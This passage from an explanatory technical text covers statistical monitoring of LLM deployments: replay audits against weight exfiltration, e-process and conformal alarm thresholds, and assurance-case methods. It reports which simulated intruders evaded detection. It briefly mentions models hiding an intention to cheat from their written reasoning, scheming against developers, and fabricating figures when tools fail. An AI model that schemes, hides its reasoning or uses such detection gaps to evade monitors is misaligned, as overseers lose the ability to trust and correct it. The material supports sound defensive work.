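*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit of this kind to protect an AI company's own model from an intruder who controls the server that runs it and tries to leak its weights through ordinary-looking answers. A separate computer records every request, answer and random seed in a tamper-resistant log. An isolated verification server then replays a random selection of the requests, and the security team reviews any large differences from the recorded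 answers.

The choice of sample has to stay secret until the answers are recorded, as it does when a provider proves only some of its outputs. It also has to be outside the intruder's control.

### Why a mismatched token is a poor alarm

The simplest replay alarm would go off whenever a token differs from the one the verifier expects. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) measured how often such mismatches occur without tampering. They replayed 250 answers from each of four open models, using the original weights and random seed, on a server that handled one request at a time.

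| Model | Tokens that differ | Answers with at least one difference | Average differences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% | 2.46 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% | 5.54 |

Fewer than 2% of tokens differ, but a gate that required every token to match would flag 41–87% of sound answers. Similarly, an exact check against FlashProve's integer model would have rejected all 192 test replies.

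A better alarm accounts for how close the choice between tokens was, as Token-DiFR does. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues sorted tokens by the margin between the verifier's two best candidates. About 10–40% of tokens differed where the margin was smallest, depending on the model, but fewer than 0.1% did where it was widest. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) describes GRIEF, a tool that searches for faults in serving software and likewise treats a near-tie as harmless and a large gap in probability as evidence of a real fault.

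Rinberg and colleagues classify each token by two measures. One is a score for how likely the token is, given the known seed and a small amount of numerical noise. The other is the token's rank among the model's choices before the software adds random noise for sampling.

- A token is safe if its score is above a threshold.
- It is suspicious if its score is too low but it ranks among the model's top choices.
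- It is dangerous if its score is too low and it also ranks further down.

In the version that Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested, a score is too low if the estimated probability is under about 0.7%, and a token is dangerous if it is outside the model's top nine choices. Token C in the earlier Token-DiFR example, which fell 3.4 behind the winner, would have an estimated probability of about 0.8%, so this rule would narrowly accept it.

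Small error rates per token add up quickly over an answer. The abstract of the paper by Rinberg and colleagues puts the false-alarm rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B at under 0.01, or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 0.01%. If errors were independent, a 300-token answer would have about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 1%, and about a 3% chance at 0.01%. Rinberg and colleagues let each operator decide how to combine scores across tokens and when to raise an alarm.

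### Adding up evidence over many answers

Combining evidence over time increases the risk of false alarms, because each new look at the data is another chance for one. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, evaluated a common method that compares recent scores with human ratings and repeats a statistical test after every new observation. The test had a 5% false-alarm rate for a single look, but repeating it produced a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

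*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a common measure of false alarms, the average run length, which is the average time a monitor runs before raising one. A monitor with a long average run length will still raise a false alarm eventually. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses a stricter standard, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit.

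Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues meet this standard with an e-process, a running total of evidence that has no tendency to grow as long as nothing is wrong. It works as follows:

1. The operator collects 125 answers while the server is known to be sound. These fix seven thresholds for the margin between the verifier's two best tokens, from zero upwards.
2. Each threshold defines an event. The event occurs if an answer contains at least one mismatched token whose margin is at or above the threshold.
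3. The operator counts how often each event occurs in another 125 sound answers and calculates a cautious upper limit, *q*, for its normal rate.
4. The evidence for each event starts at 1. After every new answer, the monitor multiplies it by a factor that depends on whether the event occurred.
5. The monitor averages the seven totals and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200.

The update formula is:

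new evidence = old evidence × [1 + λ(*A* − *q*)]

*A* is 1 if the event occurred in the latest answer and 0 if it did not. The number λ, like the size of a bet, determines how strongly that answer affects the total evidence. The monitor sets λ before checking the answer, using only earlier ones. If the event's rate in those earlier answers is at most *q*, λ is zero and the total evidence stays the same. If the rate is higher, λ rises to at most 0.5/*q*.

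For example, if *q* is 0.1, λ can be at most 5. At that cap, an answer with the event multiplies the evidence by 1 + 5 × 0.9 = 5.5, and an answer without it multiplies the evidence by 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the server is sound and the event occurs in 10% of answers, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average.

Now suppose something has changed, and the event occurs in five of the next six answers.

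| Answer | Event? | Factor | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | Yes | 5.5 | 30.3 |
| 3 | No | 0.5 | 15.1 |
| 4 | Yes | 5.5 | 83.2 |
| 5 | Yes | 5.5 | 458 |
| 6 | Yes | 5.5 | 2,516 |

Any one of the seven totals can trigger the alarm on its own if it reaches 1,400, since 1,400 divided by seven is 200. In this example, that happens at the sixth answer. The real monitor would start with a slightly smaller λ of 4.4, because it has no earlier answers to learn from.

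The limit on false alarms follows from Ville's inequality (1939). The evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games. If the gambler had more than a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200, he could stop there and hold more than 1 on average, which is impossible in such games. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 0.5%, even if the monitor runs forever. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5% for the chance that an upper limit from step 3 is too low, for a total of 1%.

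That caution makes the monitor less sensitive. If an event never occurs in the 125 calibration answers, the calculation still sets *q* at 5.6%. An event that occurs once in 1,000 sound answers could become 50 times as common without exceeding the limit. With 1,250 calibration answers, *q* would fall to about 0.6%.

### What the e-process detected and missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the e-process against two simulated intruders, one that did not know the random seed and one that knew it and kept its changes close to the normal variation between runs, at three levels of tampering. For each setting, the researchers built 1,000 streams of 250 answers and counted how many triggered an alarm.

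| Model | Intruder without the seed | With the seed, lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 0% | 45.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 5.6% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The e-process detected the intruder without the seed after a median of 6 to 14 answers, but it never detected the other intruder in six of the 12 settings. It raised no false alarms on the untampered streams.

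For comparison, the researchers applied the rule of Rinberg and colleagues and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. The rule missed the intruder without the seed every time, because the tampered tokens were plausible enough to count as suspicious, not dangerous. It also raised a false alarm on every matching untampered stream, because normal sampling sometimes picks a low-ranked token, and a benign mismatch there meets both conditions for "dangerous". Against the intruder with the seed, the rule raised an alarm on 63–100% of tampered streams but also on 98–100% of untampered ones, so an alarm was almost no evidence of tampering.

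This comparison is somewhat unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who never proposed stopping at the first dangerous token. An operator could instead count dangerous tokens and compare the total with its normal level, but this experiment did not test that.

The e-process did worst on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, both mixture-of-experts models. They produced more benign mismatches at wide margins, which raised the normal mismatch rates and made it harder to detect mismatches that weren't benign. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues suspect that rounding affects the choice of experts, but four models are too few to separate this from other causes.

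The streams also came from repeated sampling of the same 250 test answers for each setting, so the absence of false alarms is encouraging but weaker evidence than 1,000 separate deployments would provide. Tampering that the monitor missed over 250 answers might show up over several thousand. A very slow leak could make stealing an entire model impractical but still expose a small secret such as a password.

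An e-process raises an alarm about the service as a whole but does not identify which answer is bad. The bank could use it to decide when to stop relying on a provider, while still checking individual figures against tool receipts.

### When the calibration no longer fits

The 1% limit holds only if the calibration answers still represent live traffic. The mix of requests, the model, the hardware and the serving software must all stay the same. The server must also have been free of tampering during calibration, because the monitor would otherwise treat that tampering as normal.

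These conditions can fail in ordinary use. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in prompts, users, document collections and models among the reasons live traffic shifts. For example, the bank might calibrate on short answers about personal loans and later use the assistant for long reports on business loans. Longer answers have more tokens that could differ, so each event would become more common even though nothing was wrong.

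Even a small shift can eventually cause a false alarm. If *q* is 0.1 but the event now occurs in 15% of sound answers, a monitor that has learned the new rate sets λ at about 0.56. An event then multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and its absence multiplies it by 0.94. One total would reach 1,400 after roughly 600 answers. The monitor would have detected a real change, but a person would still have to find out whether tampering, an update or a new kind of customer caused it.

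The bank can reduce this risk by calibrating separately for each type of request and repeating the calibration after every software update. Each calibration requires a trusted server. If the bank recalibrated automatically on live traffic, an intruder could change the service gradually and have each step accepted as normal.

### Setting a threshold from known examples

Conformal calibration is a simpler way to set an alarm threshold. Suppose the bank has suspicion scores for 999 answers it knows to be sound, and it flags any new answer that scores above the tenth highest. If the new answer is also sound and comes from the same mix of requests, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing in the top ten and being flagged.

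Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues apply this idea to replay with a known seed in a companion paper due to appear in December 2026. They say the method gives the same false-alarm rate per token whether or not the model is nearly certain of the next word, and adds a test for each complete answer. The guarantee covers one check of one answer, so it suits a gate better than months of continuous monitoring. A gate with a 1% false-alarm rate would still hold back about 10,000 of a million sound answers.

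*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes CRC Monitor (short for conformal risk control), which uses a calibrated threshold to stop a model partway through an answer. A separate verifier model scores each step for correctness or safety, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold. The calibration counts an alarm at any step as one alarm for the whole answer, so extra steps do not push the false-alarm rate over the limit.

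To choose the threshold, the operator counts how many of *n* sound calibration answers would set off a false alarm. The threshold is acceptable if:

(false alarms + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen limit

With 99 sound answers and a limit of 5%, the operator can accept up to four false alarms. At the same limit, the operator needs at least 19 sound answers, and with exactly 19 can accept no false alarms.

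Conformal risk control needs far fewer answers than Gao's 59 because its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the false-alarm rate below the limit on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With only 19 independent answers, the actual rate would exceed 5% about 38% of the time, compared with about 5% of the time with 59. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version for operators who want that higher confidence.

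CRC Monitor checks whether an answer is right or harmless, not whether it is traceable, but the same calibration works for other scores. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the research, reports that with a false-alarm limit of 20%, the monitor caught about 75% of wrong mathematics solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 80% of those by the weaker Mistral-7B. Haiku solved 90% of the problems and Mistral 26%, so the same limit affects the two models very differently.

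| Per 1,000 solutions | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions | 100 | 740 |
| Correct alarms | 75 | 592 |
| False alarms, if the rate is 20% | 180 | 52 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 29% | 92% |

Calibration limits false alarms, but it doesn't make a poor score more informative. On a set of conversations designed to provoke harmful answers, CRC Monitor caught only 32% of the harmful ones, while e-valuator, a more complex method, caught 54%, though CRC Monitor raised its alarms earlier. On another set, for which researchers had specially trained the verifier, both methods caught about 99.5%. Schirmer and colleagues also tried replacing the mathematics verifier with the model's own confidence in its words, which takes almost no extra computation to obtain. With false alarms limited to about 30%, the monitor then caught around 50% of Mistral's errors, down from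 over 90%.

### When the checker's error rate changes

When a bank upgrades its language model, its monitor may catch a smaller share of the model's mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared programs by 17 models on a basic set of tests and on a more thorough one. Among faulty programs, 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain are more likely to pass simple tests.

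For checkers that give a score, recalibration removed this effect. Iyengar used 19 scoring models to compare wrong mathematics answers from a large and a small version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, the larger Llama model's wrong answers passed more often on 16 of the 19. After Iyengar adjusted the threshold so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, the larger one's wrong answers passed more often on only nine. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to adjust, so its users would have to add harder tests.

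Asking several checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong mathematics answers and found that a third were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of using one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On difficult science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

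These experiments test whether answers are right, but the same risk applies to any traceability check that has to interpret meaning. A stronger model might cite a passage that almost supports its claim, and a checker calibrated on more obvious errors might accept it. If the model writes 1,420 when the calculator returned 1,240, an exact comparison detects the mismatch however convincing the sentence is.

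The checker can change too. If the bank uses another company's language model to judge the assistant's answers, that company may update the model without notice. Lower scores could then mean that the assistant has become worse or that the judge has become stricter.

Li separates these cases with a fixed set of old answers that people have rated. The current judge scores them at regular intervals, and an e-process tracks the gap between its scores and the human ratings. A change in the assistant cannot affect these old answers, so a change in the gap suggests that the judge has changed. The method identified the cause in all 60 runs in which Li replaced the judge with a different version. When Li gave the judge stricter instructions, which also disturbed the main monitor, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

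The old answers need frequent rescoring. If the judge changes and the main alarm goes off long before the check on the old answers does, the method wrongly attributes the alarm to the assistant. If the judge and the assistant change at about the same time, the method attributes the alarm only to the judge, so the bank would have to repeat the evaluation with a corrected judge before trusting the assistant again.

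The bank could test its replay server in the same way by keeping a set of answers with known replay results. If those results change after a driver update, the bank should recalibrate the monitor before accusing the provider.

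## Using the monitor as evidence in an assurance case

A bank that has measured its monitor's errors still has to decide whether the lending assistant is safe enough to use. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision as a structured argument, with evidence for each step. Engineers call an assurance case about safety a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a monitor good enough for a letter to a customer may not be good enough for a payment.

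### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a framework for building assurance cases. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) defines the framework's main terms. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the train is safe". Evidence is a test result or document that establishes a fact directly related to a claim. An argument is the rule that connects evidence or several smaller claims to a larger claim. A defeater is a reason to doubt any of these.

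For example, the bank might claim that the repayment figure in every released answer matches the calculator's record. Its evidence could be a test in which the gate compared 10,000 answers with their tool receipts and made no mistakes. The bank would argue that because the gate worked in the test, it will also work in use. One defeater is that the gate might miss a number written in words. The bank could answer this by basing payouts only on the separate verified field.

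The framework's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), tells developers to search systematically for defeaters and record how they answered each one. It also asks for arguments to be deductive wherever possible, meaning the claim must be true if all the premises are.

### An argument for the lending assistant

Suppose the bank wants to claim that the assistant's repayment figures are acceptably safe to use in loan decisions. It could argue from five premises:

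1. Every figure passes through the gate before anyone acts on it.
2. The monitor detects untraceable figures at a stated rate.
3. The affordability calculator suits the decision.
4. A flag leads to a safe fallback.
5. Operating conditions match those of the calibration.

The bank also has to define "acceptably safe". *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) suggests taking the limit from the performance of an existing system, from a standard, or from people who know the setting well. Suppose the bank decides that at most 1.5 in 100,000 outputs may be untraceable figures that someone acts on.

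The bank can make sure that every figure passes through the gate by setting up the payment system to accept only figures the gate has signed. It can test this by trying to send figures by other routes, and by comparing how many figures the gate released with how many reached the payment system. But a loan officer might still copy a figure from the assistant's draft during an outage. If one figure in 1,000 bypassed the gate at random, the residual risk would hardly change, because very few of those figures would be untraceable. The greater danger is an insider who deliberately uses the same route to get 1,420 approved. The bank therefore has to close such routes even if people rarely use them.

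The bank can estimate the detection rate by planting faults and counting how many the monitor finds. If it finds 190 of 200, the measured rate is 95%, but the bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate is above about 92%. Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, as Basu's probably were. Faults copied from past incidents would make a better test. A formal proof, such as the Lean proofs for FlashProve, can support a claim about what a verifier accepts, but not one about how often a bank's whole monitoring system works.

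The monitor provides no evidence that the calculator suits the decision. That evidence has to come from lending staff who review the calculator's specification and from test cases that people work out by hand. If the calculator omits existing loans and one applicant in five has one, about 20,000 of every 100,000 figures will be traceable but wrong. The bank would gain far more by having a second team write the repayment rule from scratch than by improving the monitor.

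To test what happens after a flag, the bank could send loan officers a mix of sound and faulty drafts and measure how many faulty ones they approve. Hawkins and colleagues list human oversight as a possible fallback but warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. An officer who sees 1,420 on the screen may approve it despite the flag.

The bank has to show that live conditions still match the calibration. It can record the version of every component and compare current requests with the calibration set. Neither check measures the detection rate directly, and the bank doesn't know how many real faults the monitor misses. To estimate the rate, it could keep planting faults in live traffic, with a separate block to stop them from reaching customers. With 60 planted faults a month, a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 80% would raise the expected number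 of misses from 3 to 12.

The argument is not yet deductive, because if an applicant hides an existing loan, all five premises can be true and the figure can still be wrong. The case therefore also needs the premise that the applicant's records are accurate, supported by separate evidence such as a report from a credit agency.

### How much risk remains

Suppose one output in 10,000 is untraceable. The monitor can judge 90% of these outputs and flags 95% of those it can judge. The bank lets the outputs it cannot judge pass. Out of a million outputs, 100 are untraceable, the monitor can judge 90 of them, and it flags 85.5 on average. The other 14.5 get through, which is 1.45 in 100,000. As a formula:

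residual rate = rate of untraceable outputs × (1 − coverage × detection rate)

The residual rate just meets the bank's limit of 1.5 in 100,000. However, the formula assumes that nothing stops the monitor from working when the assistant fails. Suppose that in 5% of the cases the monitor would otherwise catch, the cause of the assistant's failure also stops the monitor from working. About 4.3 more untraceable outputs per million then get through, which raises the residual rate to 1.88 in 100,000, over the limit.

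The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions. Each row changes only one thing from the first row.

| Assumption | Untraceable outputs stopped | Residual rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage 90%, detection 95%, no shared causes | 85.5% | 1.45 |
| 5% of catches lost to a shared cause | 81.2% | 1.88 |
| 20% of catches lost to a shared cause | 68.4% | 3.16 |
| Officers approve one in ten correctly flagged answers | 77.0% | 2.31 |
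| Monitor can judge only 60% of untraceable outputs | 57.0% | 4.30 |
| Bank holds every "cannot tell", and reviewers find every fault among them | 95.5% | 0.45 |

Coverage has the largest effect in this table. With 90% coverage, even perfect detection would leave a residual rate of 1 in 100,000. A monitor might judge 90% of all outputs but only 60% of the untraceable ones, because untraceable answers often have missing records. The bank has to use the coverage for untraceable outputs in the formula, and can estimate it only by planting faults or by checking a sample of outputs in another way.

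The rate of untraceable outputs also needs evidence. The bank cannot simply count the monitor's flags, because that count leaves out the cases the monitor missed and includes false alarms. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the bank would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen outputs with another reliable method and find none untraceable. Showing that the false-alarm rate is that low takes a sample of about the same size.

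### Failures with a shared cause

A test with planted faults can overestimate how well the monitor works, because the monitor itself is usually in good condition during the test. In real use, the event that makes the assistant fail may also disable the monitor.

Suppose the bank's record system goes down. The assistant receives no income figure and invents one, as some models do when a tool fails. The same outage stops the tool receipts, so the monitor returns "cannot tell" and the answer passes. The assistant and the monitor might both have done well in separate tests, but the outage makes fabrication more likely at the same time as it prevents the monitor from detecting it.

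A faulty compiler can have the same effect if the bank uses it for both the original computation and the replay. An administrator with access to both the calculator's log and the key that signs its receipts can too. These cases need different remedies, so the bank has to look for each shared dependency separately.

Adding a second monitor helps less than a simple calculation suggests, because both monitors can fail for the same reason. If each monitor misses 14.5% of untraceable outputs and their failures are independent, both miss only 2.1% of them, or 0.21 in 100,000 outputs. But if 5% of untraceable outputs have a cause that makes both monitors miss them, and each monitor independently misses 14.5% of the rest, both miss 0.70 in 100,000 outputs, more than three times as many.

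The same problem applies to the layers of protection that AI companies use for their most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers and says that if one fails, others help to prevent or limit harm. How much the others help depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. OpenAI also acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor if its written reasoning omits an intention to cheat. Training that taught a model to cheat and to omit that intention from its reasoning would weaken two layers at once.

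A bank can look for shared causes of failure by listing everything that both the assistant and the monitor depend on, such as servers, compilers, databases, keys and staff. It should then make each one fail in a test system. For example, switching off the record system tests whether the monitor still works under conditions that might lead the assistant to invent a figure. Changing 1,240 to 1,420 in a finished answer doesn't test this, because it shows only whether the monitor can detect a wrong figure.

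Using different equipment and separate teams also reduces the risk, as it did for the Paris trains, where a separately written program predicted the signatures. But it doesn't prove independence, because two teams can work from the same mistaken specification. If the bank hasn't tested a shared dependency, it should estimate the effect in its calculation rather than assume it is zero.

### Deciding what to do about a defeater

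The record-system outage is a defeater for the claim about the detection rate, and Assurance 2.0 offers three ways to deal with it. The bank can defeat it by showing that the objection is wrong, for example if tests reveal that receipts continue during an outage. It can mitigate the problem by holding every "cannot tell" answer while the record system is down. Or it can accept the remaining doubt as a known risk. The bank could not accept a shared cause that raised the residual rate to 1.88 in 100,000, because its limit is 1.5 in 100,000.

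*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these options to a case by Goemans and colleagues about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the case is that incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within a day. Goemans and colleagues list a defeater for the supporting evidence but do not say whether they would mitigate or accept it. Under Assurance 2.0, the case fails if a significant doubt remains that nobody can remove or reduce, and the people who build the case decide how much evidence is enough.

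Some engineers measure confidence by counting how many defeaters they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that they write 4|5 if they have resolved four out of five, and that this method doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. In the lending case, the score is 4|5 whether the only unresolved problem is that officers occasionally copy a figure from a draft or that the calculator omits existing loans, even though the calculator's fault could affect a fifth of all decisions. Anyone could also improve the score by adding and resolving trivial defeaters.

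### AMLAS and the monitor's place in the system

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For each stage, AMLAS provides an argument pattern, a template that developers complete with their own claims and evidence. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage if, for example, the model fails verification under certain conditions.

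The method starts from the dangers of the whole system and derives measurable requirements from them. In one example by Hawkins and colleagues, a car has to identify pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. For the neural network, this becomes a requirement that the rectangles it draws around people be no more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension. The bank could similarly turn "state the affordable repayment correctly" into "the figure in the answer equals the figure in the latest calculator receipt for this applicant".

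AMLAS allows developers to demand less of a machine-learning component when other parts of the system provide redundancy. A gate that compares 1,420 with the receipt provides such redundancy, so the bank could accept a language model that sometimes garbles figures. This is only reasonable if the gate keeps working when the model fails, so the bank first has to address anything that could make both fail together.

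The AMLAS argument also assumes that the requirements given to the component are correct. The safety case for the whole system has to justify that assumption, for example by showing that the requirements take existing loans into account.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly about offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before anyone uses it. They expect some of their guidance, especially the parts on safety requirements and data, to help with other kinds of machine learning. A bank that rents a language model usually cannot inspect its training data, so it would struggle to complete the data and training stages. It could still use the stages on scope, requirements and deployment.

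### SMIRK, a published case with a monitor

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) uses AMLAS to build a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, a system that brakes a car automatically when it is about to hit a pedestrian. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and the researchers limited it to clear daylight on a country road with at most one pedestrian. AMLAS still required 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

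SMIRK's monitor checks whether inputs are familiar, not whether outputs are traceable, so it would not detect a hardware fault that corrupted the braking decision for a familiar image. The case is useful here because it shows in detail how a monitor can change a system's risks.

The system works as follows:

1. The radar finds an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
2. A neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
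3. If it finds one, the monitor checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If confidence is high enough after these checks, SMIRK applies the brakes.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It was trained on SMIRK's training images, so it usually reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. SMIRK rejects an object if the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, and keeps rejecting that object in later images. The researchers switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres because it was unreliable at that range.

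The monitor was meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. It was tested with simple shapes such as cones and pyramids, first on the developers' test images and then on a separate set. Engineers who had not helped develop the neural network led the second test.

| Measure | Limit | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image within 80 m, developers' test | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% |
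| False detections per image within 80 m, independent test | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, developers' test | 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, independent test | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

SMIRK exceeded the limit on false detections in both tests without the monitor, but met every limit in the table with it. Some of the false detections were of real pedestrians whose position the network had marked too inaccurately, so they might not have caused ghost braking.

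In the independent test, the monitor also increased the number of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. All the additional misses were at this range, where the car has the least room to stop. About 92% of the additional misses were images of a male construction worker, a type of pedestrian absent from the training data, which is presumably why the monitor rejected him.

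This problem was hard to see in the developers' own test, where the monitor added only 20 misses within 50 metres. Checking the overall limit did not reveal it either, since 3.2% is well below 7%. Across all distances, SMIRK with the monitor missed the construction worker in 3.8% of his images and the woman in the independent test in 0.13% of hers. A bank could have a similar problem if it calibrated its monitor mostly on employees and later used it for self-employed applicants. It should therefore report error rates for separate groups of applicants as well as the average.

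SMIRK's safety case depends on an attentive driver as the fallback, who can still brake when SMIRK misses a pedestrian but has no chance to prevent it from braking for no reason. This partly explains why Borg and colleagues accepted different limits for the two dangers.

In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian was running towards a fast car from 20 metres away, and braking barely slowed the car. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes. The researchers warn that the simulator had very little variety in its non-pedestrian objects, so the tests don't show how SMIRK would respond to a dog or a rubbish bin. The assurance case also excludes deliberate attacks, which a bank's assurance case would have to cover.

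### Safety cases for advanced AI

A limited search found no safety case for an advanced AI system from 2025 or 2026 that relies on traceable outputs, though it may have missed one. The cases it found rely on other claims. For example, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) concerns the claim that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes.

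In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, with full safety cases as a long-term aim. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines do not cover deployment but recommend tamper-proof records of what AI agents do. Such records could support claims about traceability, though OpenAI recommends them for investigating incidents.

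Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that safety cases can prevent the release of dangerous models. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under pressure to let development continue, and companies could get a stamp of approval for dangerous work. This objection is weaker against the bank's claim about repayment figures, because each figure can be checked against a calculator record. It would be stronger if the bank claimed that the assistant could never cause harm.
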